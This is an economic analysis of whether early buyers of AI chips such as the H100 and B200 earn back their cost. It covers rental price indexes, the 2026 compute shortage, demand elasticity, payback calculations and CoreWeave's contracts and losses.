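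The simple formula for chips does not include the 28% loss. New software needed faster machines, so old PCs became less useful even at tasks they had once done well. Geske and colleagues note that two 200-megahertz PCs cannot run a program that needs a 400-megahertz machine. After allowing for cheaper new PCs, having a processor one generation behind made almost no difference to a PC's price, but being two generations behind lowered it by more than a third, and three by about 70%.

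AI chips are easier to combine than PCs, but an old server lacks the fast links of a newer rack, so it may be worth less than expected from its arithmetic speed. In the PC study, this kind of obsolescence came to about 8% a year. Adding 8% a year to the chip example raises the required rent from $3.33 to $3.85 an hour.

The study supports the premise that cheaper new equipment lowers the value of old equipment. Its sample leaves out PCs that owners threw away, so the average loss was probably larger than 77%. The study doesn't measure what the PCs earned for their owners, so it can't show whether early buyers made money. But companies kept buying PCs throughout the 1990s, which makes sense only if they expected each machine to pay for itself within a few years.

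### How Bitcoin miners decided when to buy

Bitcoin mining gives a more direct test of the theory, because outsiders can observe miners' income and total computing power. Miners run computers that guess numbers, and the first to find a valid one wins new bitcoins and transaction fees. The Bitcoin software makes valid numbers harder to find as computing power grows, so someone wins about every ten minutes however many machines take part. Each unit of computing power therefore earns an equal share of the total reward, and every new machine reduces the income of the others.

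In *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018), miners add machines only when income per unit of computing reaches a ceiling, and the new machines then push income back down. The ceiling falls at the same rate as the cost of mining hardware. In a range below the ceiling, income is too low to attract new machines but high enough to keep the old ones running.

If rewards grow steadily and there is no uncertainty, the ceiling equals (r + g) times the cost of a machine, including its future electricity. This is the user-cost formula without failures. In the model, too, faster progress raises the income miners need when they buy.

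The economists fitted the model to two periods, using the dollar value of mining rewards to predict total computing power. They estimated that the cost of mining power fell 69% a year from April 2011 to January 2013, when most miners used GPUs, and 53% a year from October 2014 to March 2017, when they used chips built only for mining. With just two fitted numbers for each period, the model closely matched the growth in computing power over the 608 days of the first period and the 913 days of the second. It also predicted the later part of the second period well when fitted only to the earlier part. The first period had too few bursts of buying for the same test.

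Miners thus kept buying hardware that became obsolete much faster than AI chips do. According to a summary of the 2021 published version of Prat and Walter's paper, miners spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment and earned limited income from creating new coins. Competition seems to have kept miners as a group from making large, lasting profits, though the study did not track individual buyers' returns.

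Two cases from Bitcoin mining show where a simple break-even calculation can go wrong. Prat and Walter left out the period in 2013 and 2014 when miners switched to specialised chips, because miners' income fell far below its earlier trend. This looks like the one-off fall in costs that hurts existing owners, although GPU owners could sell their machines to gamers. When the price of Bitcoin rose by 30% or more in a day, delivery delays kept miners from getting new machines fast enough, so income briefly went above the ceiling and existing owners received a windfall.

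Uncertainty also raises the net rent that buyers need, because new machines limit owners' gains in good times but nothing similar limits their losses in bad times. If rewards grow on average at the cost of capital, the model adds half their yearly variance to r + g. For AI rents with a standard deviation of 30% a year, the same addition would raise the required net rent from $3.33 to about $3.62 an hour.

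### Where free entry fails for AI chips

Bitcoin mining comes close to the free entry that the theory assumes, but the market for AI computing does not. H100 rents rose 40% by May 2026, which could not have happened if anyone could buy and install Blackwell chips without delay at a steadily falling price.

Chipmakers cannot expand output quickly when demand jumps, so the price of new chips may rise. *AI Token Futures Market* reports that H100 prices went from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. This helped anyone who had already bought, since competitors had to pay more for the same computing power. But buyers who paid $40,000 risked a 35% fall in price, even before better chips came out, if the H100 went back to the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives for 2025.

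Nvidia's pricing power complicates the theory further. The same paper puts Nvidia's share of the market for advanced AI chips at over 80%, so its decisions largely determine the price. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that customers would lose money by switching to rivals' chips even if those chips were free. Huang has an interest in saying so, and Google and Amazon use large numbers of their own chips. But many smaller buyers depend on Nvidia's software and have fewer alternatives.

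If customers will pay high rents for computing, Nvidia can raise the price of new chips until it captures most of the extra profit. New buyers then earn only a normal return, while existing owners keep their gains. A sudden price cut would hurt existing owners. Patel and colleagues' estimate of Nvidia's markup implies that it could cut prices by 30% and still charge 2.8 times its costs. Nvidia has some reason to avoid sharp cuts, because customers who expect them will pay less for the next generation.

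Companies that design their own chips can also add capacity when a neocloud cannot. Google's computing costs are so low that it could earn a good return at a rent that would leave a neocloud with a loss. An early buyer who predicts Nvidia's prices correctly can still lose money if Google adds enough cheaper capacity.

Parts shortages could protect existing owners from new competitors. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) compares a normal market with one in which memory remains scarce. In the normal market, replacing an H100 with a Rubin chip becomes profitable as soon as the price of output is slightly above Rubin's full cost, so owners upgrade on schedule. In the shortage, new hardware is too expensive and owners keep their old chips longer. Newcomers then pay more for equipment while competing with old chips that keep prices low. This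 protection lasts only as long as old chips can meet most of the demand. Once they cannot, rents have to rise enough to make new chips profitable.

An electricity shortage also keeps competitors out, but more of the gain goes to whoever controls the power supply. A neocloud that rents its building may have to share higher chip rents with its landlord when the lease comes up for renewal, while an owner with its own site and grid connection keeps the increase.

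## What each generation of chip has rented for since 2020

The case against buying early depends on cheaper new chips pushing down the rent on old ones. H100 rents fell from 2023 until October 2025, then rose for much of 2026, while Nvidia was selling more of the H100's successors than ever. The measured size of both the fall and the rise depends heavily on which price an index records.

### How the price indexes differ

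AI computing has no central exchange, so indexes use different kinds of prices. Some use advertised prices, some use what customers paid for completed rentals, and some use the terms of contracts lasting a year or more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the first two kinds for the same week in October 2026. An index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

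Asking prices are the easiest to collect. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks them for 17 GPU models, taking the median price at each provider and then the median across providers, so a small marketplace counts as much as Microsoft. In early November 2026, H200 listings ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft's Azure, partly because sellers attach the chip to different servers.

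Asking prices are also slow to react. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers set an on-demand price and change it only when too many chips are idle or nearly all are rented, so in a shortage the chips sell out before the price moves. Most renting is done under private contracts of six months or longer, so SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers each month and publishes the middle half of the prices they report for one-year H100 contracts. It also arranges some rentals itself, so it sees real deals but takes part in the market it measures.

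SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a second index, an hourly weighted average of several kinds of price that gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. For the H100, the index also includes the contract survey.

Silicon Data, another price-tracking company, follows on-demand prices at neoclouds. Ornn Compute follows spot rents, which customers pay for capacity at short notice. The newest index comes from Platts, the S&P Global division known for its oil and gas prices. 吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that Platts began publishing daily prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in December 2026. Platts quotes on-demand rentals and interruptible ones, which the seller can cut off, in both dollars per GPU-hour and dollars per million output tokens.

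The next table gives four prices for the H100 in December 2025. The Silicon Data figure is for 17 December and comes from Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*.

| Measure | H100 rent per hour, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis composite | $2.81 |
| SemiAnalysis on-demand range | $2.20–3.00 |
| Silicon Data | $2.10 |
| SemiAnalysis one-year contract | $1.45–2.00 |

The indexes can differ in trend as well as level. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the composite never moved by more than three cents, while the midpoint of the one-year contract range rose from about $1.73 to $2.35. The composite did not show the start of the shortage, so contracts are the better guide to how the market was changing.

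### The A100 and older chips

The A100 rented for about $4 an hour in 2020. By December 2025 the rent had fallen by two thirds, to $1.35, according to Silicon Data. Sarı reports a median asking price of $1.94 in early November 2026, so the rent has roughly halved over six years, an average fall of 11% a year.

In theory, rents should have fallen with the cost of new computing, by a third each year. An A100 would then rent for about $0.36 an hour now, less than a fifth of the actual price. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figure is what large clouds charged, while the recent median includes many cheaper sellers and mixes A100s with 40 and 80 gigabytes of memory. Correcting for the cheaper sellers would probably make the fall look even smaller.

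Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's November 2025 earnings call that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*). Owners can always fill old chips by cutting the rent enough, so utilisation alone proves little. But the A100 still rented for $1.35 an hour, more than three times the $0.40 it plausibly costs to run at an efficient site.

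Chips from before 2020 have done worse. Sarı groups the V100 with four other old models and finds that the group's median asking price fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or about 22% a year. Over the same period, the median for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023, which includes the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though much of that increase must come from expensive chips such as the B300 joining the group after October 2024.

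The shortage of 2026 therefore did not raise the rent of every chip. Used PCs in the 1990s likewise lost much extra value only once they were two generations behind. AI chips seem to reach that point later, since the A100's rent has recovered even though it is three generations behind.

### The H100 from shortage to slump

H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour in 2023 and soon passed $8, according to *$2 H100s* by Cheah, a co-founder of the inference company Featherless.AI. Cheah describes startups racing to train a model before their next round of fundraising. By early 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85. In August 2024, customers who bid for a few days or weeks of computing could rent an H100 for $1–2 an hour.

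People who say H100 rents collapsed usually start from the $8 peak. Customers on contracts saw a much smaller fall, as the two SemiAnalysis series show:

| Period | Composite | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | no figure | $2.70–3.40 |
| July–December 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| January–March 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
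| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | $2.10–2.70 |

From the second half of 2023 to October 2025, the composite fell by 57% and the midpoint of the contract range fell by 43%, from just under $3 to $1.70. Cheah's account of 2023 doesn't fit these contract prices very well. In that account, providers demanded more than $4 an hour for commitments of three to five years, typically with half or all of the money up front. Young startups with few alternatives probably paid much more than the customers in the middle of the survey.

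Cheah attributes the slump mostly to a glut of chips and weaker demand for training, rather than to better chips from Nvidia. Buyers had waited six months or more for H100s in 2023, and many of the delayed deliveries arrived together in 2024. By then, startups that had reserved computing to train their own models were finding it cheaper to adapt free ones such as Llama 3. Adapting a model usually takes no more than four servers, while training even a small one from scratch takes 16 or more. The startups had already committed to paying for the chips, so they sublet them at whatever price they could get.

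Demand from the biggest developers also shrank, because they were building their own clusters. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world needed 16 or more H100 servers to train models, and that clusters of that size outnumbered those teams. Customers running small models could use cheaper chips such as Nvidia's L40S, which had a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price.

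The timing supports this account. Contract prices for the H100 fell by $1.35 between early 2023 and October 2025, and $1.05 of that came before the end of 2024, when very few customers had Blackwell chips. Price-performance was also improving slowly, at only 6% a year until mid-2024. Expectations of Blackwell may have played some part, since SemiAnalysis says neoclouds cut prices to keep their chips rented before the next generation arrived. But most of the fall came from an oversupply of H100s, which can cause losses for owners even when chips aren't improving.

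The later fall best fits the premise. The contract midpoint fell 13%, from $1.95 to $1.70, between the second quarter of 2025 and October, as Blackwell deliveries grew.

### The Princeton note of December 2025

Two months after that low, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argued in a note that rents showed weak demand for older chips. He was answering Nvidia's claim that chips move to less demanding work as they age, from training to inference and then to general computing. He argued that this would support a useful life of five or six years only if there were enough buyers for the old chips, new supply didn't crowd those chips out, and rents were high enough to justify what owners paid.

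Kshirsagar thought rents failed this test. H100 rents had dropped about 70% from their peak, and rents for both the H100 and the A100 had "collapsed to their OpEx + a small margin", or little more than the cost of running the chips. Kshirsagar predicted that once Blackwell arrived in volume, H100s in data centres short of power would be uneconomic "at any rental price".

The numbers did not support the claim about margins even then. Running an H100 costs between $0.30 and $1.07 an hour in cash, depending on the site. If customers rent it 70% of the time, that comes to $0.43–1.53 per rented hour, which leaves the owner $0.57–1.67 from a rent of $2.10. Only owners with the highest running costs were close to earning just enough "to keep the lights on".

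Silicon Data's prices put the A100's rent at 64% of the H100's, although Nvidia had sold the H100 as three times as powerful. By that measure, customers were paying almost twice as much for each unit of work on the A100, which suggests they still wanted the older chip. Kshirsagar also expected the H100 to rent for far more than the A100 if demand for old chips were healthy, and took the narrow gap as a sign of weak demand, but it can equally mean that demand was strong.

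Rents then rose, though Carmen Li, who founded Silicon Data, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that many people had expected prices to "keep going down forever". On-demand prices at neoclouds rose by 15–20% from January for the A100, H100 and B200. By April the midpoint of the one-year H100 contract range was 39% higher than in December. The $2.74 for completed rentals in October 2026 is 30% above the Silicon Data price that Kshirsagar quoted, though the two indexes may not measure the same thing.

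The forecast was wrong about 2026, but part of its reasoning still holds. A site with no spare electricity is better off replacing its old chips if new ones rent for enough. The note's second condition, that new supply must not far exceed demand, has not really been tested, because customers took the new chips as fast as Nvidia could deliver them.

### The rise of 2026

The price of one-year H100 contracts passed $2 an hour in late January 2026, rose another 15–20% within a month, and was heading for a similar increase in March. SemiAnalysis reports that customers paid $14 an hour for spare B200s at Amazon and had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Half the providers it asked had no block of 64 Hopper chips to rent. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed at two or three years earlier, and some tenants divided up their clusters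 and sublet them.

Long contracts normally come with a discount, but in April some buyers paid more than the on-demand price at the time to secure future supply, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Rental prices rose the most for newer chips. Tunguz, an investor who follows the Ornn index, reports that the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) gives an Ornn price of $8.92 for early December, up from $6.38 three months before. An owner renting out B200s by the hour was then earning almost four times as much per chip as in early March.

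The table shows the most recent prices. The asking prices are Sarı's medians for early November. The readings of $9.52 and $10.85 are for 28 November and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | Median asking price | Other recent prices |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.94 | |
| H100 | $3.92 | $2.74 (completed neocloud rentals, October) |
| H200 | $4.61 | |
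| B200 | $7.99 | $8.92 (Ornn, early December), $9.52 (implied rent) |
| B300 | $9.32 | $10.85 (implied rent) |

The H100's asking rent is about $3.90, which is 83% of its starting rent of $4.70 in 2023. The median for customers who commit in advance is lower, at $3.26.

Nvidia now uses these prices to promote its chips. *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports that Kress, by then also interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, even though Rubin was already shipping in volume. Kress also said the rent on a B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch.

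"Up to twice" is the best case, and it depends on the starting price. Doubling a contract signed at the low of $1.70 gives $3.40, close to what Sarı finds for reserved H100s. Doubling one from 2023 would give about $6, more than twice the top of the one-year contract range in April 2026. Nvidia also gains when buyers believe that its chips hold their value, because they will then pay more for new ones. Still, H100 rents rose in 2026 in both the contract survey and Silicon Data's on-demand prices, in line with Kress's claim.

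The rental market showed some signs of easing by December. The B300's rent dropped 5.7% in the last week of November, while the B200's rose. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for tenants (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). The 2024 slump began in a similar way. Parekh reports that SpaceX also cut what it charges for Blackwell chips. But 中财网 found spot rents stable overall after a one-off dip in on-demand prices, which it attributes to a change in regulation.

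### Shortage as an explanation

Rents can rise because chips are scarce or because each chip has become more useful. The evidence for scarcity in 2026 is strong. According to SemiAnalysis, when memory prices jumped, server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost. Some operators delayed or dropped planned data centres because the returns now looked too low, which further reduced the supply of chips for rent.

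Electricity and buildings have been scarce too. When an analyst asked Kress how Nvidia decides who gets its chips, the answer was that Nvidia considers whether a customer has the land, power and buildings to switch the machines on in the quarter they arrive. 吳 reports that 451 Research, an S&P Global consultancy, estimates that the GPU servers due to ship by the end of 2030 will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data centre capacity.

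中财网 notes a worry among investors that Nvidia will ship more chips than data centres can install. This would at first help owners of working chips, because chips in a warehouse don't compete for customers. The buyers of the stored chips would be paying for them but earning no rent as the chips aged.

### Better models as an explanation

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has argued that an H100 is worth more than it was three years earlier. The same chip can now run much better models, so an hour of its time produces more valuable work. If he is right, software progress at least offsets the value lost to newer hardware.

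Tunguz sees support for this in the timing of price rises. Every major model release since September 2025 came shortly before or during a jump in B200 rents. He adds that GPT-5.5, which can take in very long texts, needs the extra memory that Blackwell provides. The timing is weak evidence, because developers release major models so often that most price jumps will fall near one by chance.

Whether more output per chip raises rents depends on how customers respond to cheaper output. Suppose the world has K chips and each produces *a* units of useful output an hour, so total output is *a*K. Customers buy more when the price P is lower, and their price elasticity ε is the percentage by which purchases rise for each 1% fall in price:

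quantity bought = A × P^(−ε)

A stands for the overall size of demand. For customers to buy all the output, the price must settle at:

P = (A ÷ *a*K)^(1/ε)

If companies that run models compete away their own profits, and other costs are small, a chip-hour rents for what its output sells for, which is *a* × P:

rent = *a*^(1 − 1/ε) × (A ÷ K)^(1/ε)

With a fixed number of chips, the rent rises with *a* only if 1 − 1/ε is positive, which requires ε to be greater than 1. All customer spending goes to chip rent, so the rent per chip can rise only if customers spend more in total. When output gets cheaper, total spending rises only if the amount customers buy grows by a larger proportion than the price falls.

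The next table shows what happens when software doubles the output of every chip.

| Price elasticity of demand | Price of output | Rent per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −75% | −50% |
| 1 | −50% | no change |
| 1.5 | −37% | +26% |
| 2 | −29% | +41% |

Software gains are large enough for this to matter a lot. *GATE* cites estimates implying that the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 each year. *The Price of Progress*, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the yearly gain from better algorithms at about threefold. With a threefold gain and no new chips, rents would rise by 73% in a year if the elasticity were 2, and fall by two thirds if it were 0.5.

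A better model can also do things that an older one can't, however much output the older one produces. If customers start paying for an AI agent to write whole programs, they are buying something that was not for sale in 2023. This raises A, the size of demand in the formula, and a larger A raises rents whatever the elasticity. Patel's claim is much more convincing for new abilities like this than for software that produces the same answers more cheaply.

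### How customers have responded to lower prices

Kress told analysts that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May 2026 and argued that the resulting growth in use had increased demand for computing. As evidence, Kress cited OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where the number of tokens processed each week had grown 3.5-fold in three months and 35-fold in a year.

These figures are compatible with an elasticity above 1 but aren't enough to establish it. The price fell over six months, while the 3.5-fold growth in use took three months. If both changes had happened over the same period, customers would be spending 40% more and the implied elasticity would be about 1.4. Use was also growing quickly for other reasons, such as better models and new customers, and OpenRouter may have won business from other sellers.

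Data on business spending suggest a lower elasticity. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that use of AI surged as tokens got cheaper, while growth in spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, said that the businesses using AI the most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model now does much of their work. If the elasticity were well above 1, price cuts of this size should have made spending grow faster. SemiAnalysis also described demand for tokens in the spring as "relatively inelastic (for now)", reasoning that companies that get back five to ten times what they spend on AI will not stop buying it because the price rises.

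For the uses that customers already have, the elasticity over a few months is therefore probably close to 1 or below it. In that case, more efficient software by itself did little to raise rents in 2026 and may have lowered them. Demand grew faster than the supply of working chips, and better models added to demand mainly by giving customers new reasons to buy. Low elasticity also magnifies the effect of a shortage on rents. If demand grows by half while the number of chips stays the same, rents rise 22% with an elasticity of 2 and 125% with an elasticity of 0.5. Low elasticity would also make rents fall further if supply catches up.

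The response could be larger over several years, since companies need time to reorganise their work around cheap AI. Too little time has passed to measure it.

Falling token prices also raise doubts about how long rents can stay this high. After a 60% price cut, a chip has to produce 2.5 times as many tokens to earn the same income. If better software triples a chip's output each year, the chip produces about 1.7 times as many tokens after six months, which would leave its income roughly 30% lower. Yet B200 rents rose by 40% between September and December.

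Part of the gap may come from how analysts measure token prices, since customers who switch to a cheaper model lower the average without any chip earning less. Developers must cover the rest from their profit margins or their investors' money. Phillips takes this view and expects it to delay lasting profits in the industry. Developers can bear this for a while if they fear losing customers for lack of computing, but chip owners should not count on rents that developers' sales cannot cover.

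### Old chips relative to new ones

When rents rise across the market, an old chip can earn more even as it falls further behind newer ones. In early March 2026 the B200 rented for $0.28 an hour more than the H200, according to Tunguz, so the older chip earned 88% as much. Six weeks later the gap was $1.80. The H200's rent had risen by more than half, to $3.15, but it now earned 64% as much as the B200. Sarı's asking prices for November put the figure at 58%. Cheaper computing from new chips should lower an old chip's relative rent in this way, but a general shortage hid the decline by raising rents overall.

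Old chips still rent for much more than their relative performance would suggest. On large models, a GB300 produces about 17 times as much as an H100, but the asking price of a B300, which has the same kind of GPU, is only 2.4 times that of an H100. A customer who runs large models and can choose freely would take the B300, but many can't choose. In early November, sellers confirmed that they had stock for 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings, though for many others the stock was unknown.

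Other tenants may prefer the H100. SemiAnalysis finds that it can still offer the best value for training, and small models gain less from the fast links in a Blackwell rack. Rental prices can't be used to identify which H100 customers would rather have had a different chip.

The difference will matter when new chips become easy to get. With free entry, the user-cost formula puts the rent on a new $40,000 chip at roughly $4 an hour. An H100 would then be worth $2 an hour for a job the new chip does twice as fast, and $0.24 for a job the new chip does 17 times as fast, which is less than the H100 costs to run. How far H100 rents fall after the shortage will depend on how many of its customers have each kind of job, which none of the indexes records.

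## What buyers in different years have earned back

By September 2026, an H100 bought in late 2023 had earned back its price in most plausible cases. One bought in mid-2024 was close, and chips bought in late 2025 still had about 60% of their price to recover. The number of hours that customers paid for mattered almost as much as the year of purchase.

### Four purchases compared

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, gives the example of an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. Customers rent it for 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time, and each rented hour costs the owner $0.40 in cash. At the spot rents of the time, the chip earns about $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. The owner recovers the $40,000 after about 17 months.

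The table below repeats this calculation for four purchases, with one correction. An idle chip still takes up space that the owner pays for, so the running cost applies to all 8,760 hours of the year:

yearly net rent = hourly rent × 6,132 − hourly running cost × 8,760

H100 rents come from SemiAnalysis's composite index, with estimates for the quarters between its published figures. The H100 bought in 2025 costs $4,000 less because the chip's price had fallen by that amount. The B200's price is the Bank of Italy's figure of $41,700 per GPU for a Blackwell rack, plus an assumed $8,300 for network and storage. Its running cost is an assumed $0.60 an hour, since it draws more power than an H100. B200 rents follow Ornn's spot prices from March 2026, when they were $2.31, and the calculation assumes the same rent for the previous five months.

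| | H100, October 2023 | H100, July 2024 | H100, October 2025 | B200, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | $40,000 | $40,000 | $36,000 | $50,000 |
| Hours rented per year | 6,132 | 6,132 | 6,132 | 6,132 |
| Running cost per year | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 | $5,300 |
| Average hourly rent, year 1 | $5.40 | $3.80 | $2.80 | $4.10 |
| Average hourly rent, year 2 | $3.50 | $2.90 | | |
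| Average hourly rent, year 3 | $2.80 | $2.75 (3 months) | | |
| Net rent to September 2026 | $61,200 | $37,400 | $13,700 | $19,900 |
| Payback date | April 2025 | December 2026 | June 2028, if rents hold | May 2027, if rents hold |
| Present value of that rent at 10% | $54,600 | $34,000 | $13,000 | $19,000 |
| Present value of that rent at 15% | $51,800 | $32,500 | $12,700 | $18,500 |

The 2023 result is within 6% of Zeoli's three-year total of $65,000. The last two rows discount each year's net rent back to the date of purchase. If the discounted total is higher than the purchase cost, the owner has already earned a return above the discount rate, even if the chip earns nothing more. The 2023 buyer's total was well above the purchase cost at both rates, so the premise that early chips do not earn back their cost is false for this buyer.

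Whether the other buyers earn a 10% return by September 2029 depends on future rents. The H100 bought in July 2024 would have to rent for an average of only $1.04 an hour over the next three years. The B200 would have to average $2.99, a third of its early December rent. The H100 bought in October 2025 would have to average $2.15, only about a fifth below the latest rent of $2.75. If H100 rents fell by a third a year, in line with the cost of computing, the October 2025 buyer would recover only about 79% of the chip's price after allowing for a 10% return.

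The buyer who waited longest to get an H100 has the least room for error, because they saved 10% on the hardware but missed two years of much higher rents.

### Idle hours and fixed contracts

These results overstate what some owners earned, because SemiAnalysis's composite gives extra weight to hyperscalers, which charge more than neoclouds, and few owners rented every chip at hourly prices. The next table shows the net rent by September 2026 under two other assumptions. In one, customers rent the chip for only half the hours in the year. In the other, the owner signs a new one-year contract each year at the middle of the range in SemiAnalysis's survey. Under these contracts, the customer pays for reserved hours whether or not it uses them, so the chip earns rent for 95% of the year, with the rest left for repairs.

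| Chip and purchase date | Purchase cost | Spot rents, 70% of hours | Spot rents, 50% of hours | One-year contracts, 95% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2023 | $40,000 | $61,200 | $40,700 | $45,100 |
| H100, July 2024 | $40,000 | $37,400 | $24,500 | $33,300 |
| H100, October 2025 | $36,000 | $13,700 | $8,800 | $10,600 |
| B200, October 2025 | $50,000 | $19,900 | $12,700 | no figure |

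At 50% utilisation, the 2023 buyer barely recovers the purchase price in three years. With contracts, the buyer recovers it in about two and a half years, and the net rent, discounted at 10%, has a present value of $40,100, almost exactly the price of the chip. The contract figures are probably closer than the spot figures to what an ordinary neocloud earned. They show a normal return rather than a windfall, but the owner still has a working chip whose rent has since risen.

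Contracts helped because they kept the chip rented for more of the year. If customers had paid contract prices for only 70% of the year, the 2023 chip would have brought in $30,400 and would not yet have paid for itself.

### CoreWeave's contracts and loans

CoreWeave is the largest test of whether buying early pays off for a company with little other income. It tries to install each new generation of Nvidia chips as soon as it ships. On the August 2026 earnings call, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company was the first cloud provider to get a Rubin rack running. CoreWeave built its business on take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay for the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. According to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, contracts on new capacity average about five years.

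Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, described a typical five-year contract on the August call. CoreWeave pays for the equipment upfront with loans, customers' advance payments and its own capital. Once the chips are running, the rent repays the loan within the contract's term and leaves cash over. When the contract ends, CoreWeave owns the chips free of debt and can rent them out again. Agrawal said the company doesn't count on income from this second rental when it decides whether a contract is worth signing.

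A rough calculation shows what such a contract has to charge. Suppose CoreWeave borrows the full $50,000 for a B200 at 7.9%, its average cost of debt, and repays it in five equal yearly instalments:

$50,000 × 0.079 ÷ (1 − 1.079⁻⁵) = about $12,500 a year

Adding $5,300 of running costs and dividing by 8,322 paid hours gives a cost of $2.14 an hour, before staff and other overheads. A five-year contract at the B200's rent of early March 2026 would have paid only 17 cents an hour more than this. A contract at half of December's spot rent would cover the cost twice over.

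The lenders rely on these contracts more than on the chips. *The Second Contract*, by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that the loan agreements tie borrowing limits to contracted revenue and forbid CoreWeave to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. They also use straight-line depreciation over six years with no resale value. Zeoli adds that loans backed by GPUs typically fall due over three to five years, before the customer's contract ends. If rents collapse after the loan is repaid, CoreWeave's shareholders bear the loss.

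Investors charge CoreWeave very different rates depending on what secures the debt. MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* describes an $8.5 billion loan with an investment-grade rating at under 6%. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November the company was preparing another loan tied to customer contracts, with early talks pointing to 7–7.5%, about half the yield on its junk bonds. Lenders evidently trust the customers' promises much more than they trust the company. Their trust in the customers has limits, because $41.6 billion of CoreWeave's $46.9 billion of debt is a claim on the company itself, not just on the equipment.

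CoreWeave also depends heavily on a few customers. Microsoft provided about 67% of its revenue in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the largest customer's share had dropped to 36%, and a second customer accounted for another 26%. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the largest customer's payments still rose in the first half of the year. Its share fell because CoreWeave's total revenue more than doubled. CoreWeave lists Microsoft as a competitor, and a customer that can build its own data centres has a strong position when its contract comes up for renewal.

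### Renewal prices

Early evidence on renewals is good for CoreWeave. It signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip. According to AllMind's *CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, its average prices for the A100, H100, H200 and L40 all rose in the first quarter of 2026. It raised prices across its products by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the summer. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that CoreWeave's Ampere and Hopper chips were priced 30–50% higher in the third quarter than in the second.

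The figures for these increases come from management's remarks, and CoreWeave doesn't publish a price index. The increases also apply to few chips so far. In August, Agrawal called the capacity due for renewal "a very limited part of our fleet".

The larger test will come in 2027, when Intrator has said more than 130,000 GPUs come off contract, and in 2028, when about 170,000 more do. The title of 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) overstates what he said, because he described customers competing for the chips, not signed renewals. If the shortage ends before then, CoreWeave will have to rent out those chips in a weaker market, although the loans on them should be repaid by that time.

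### What CoreWeave's shareholders earned

CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how good rents can still leave a loss for shareholders.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,661m |
| Operating income | $207m |
| Interest | $846m |
| Net loss | $709m |
| Cash from operations | $1,975m |
| Cash spent on equipment | $9,441m |

Operating income, which is what remains after running costs, staff and depreciation, was positive. The business therefore covered the cost of its chips, as measured in its accounts, but had almost nothing left as a return on the money invested. Interest was four times operating income. Including losses of $740 million and $626 million in the first two quarters, shareholders' losses for the year so far come to about $2.1 billion.

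CoreWeave's operating profit depends on depreciating its equipment over six years. In the second quarter, its adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation was $1.5 billion, and its adjusted operating income was $128 million. Depreciation and similar charges were therefore about $1.4 billion. If nearly all of this came from equipment with a six-year life, a five-year life would have added about $280 million to the charges and turned the operating profit into a loss.

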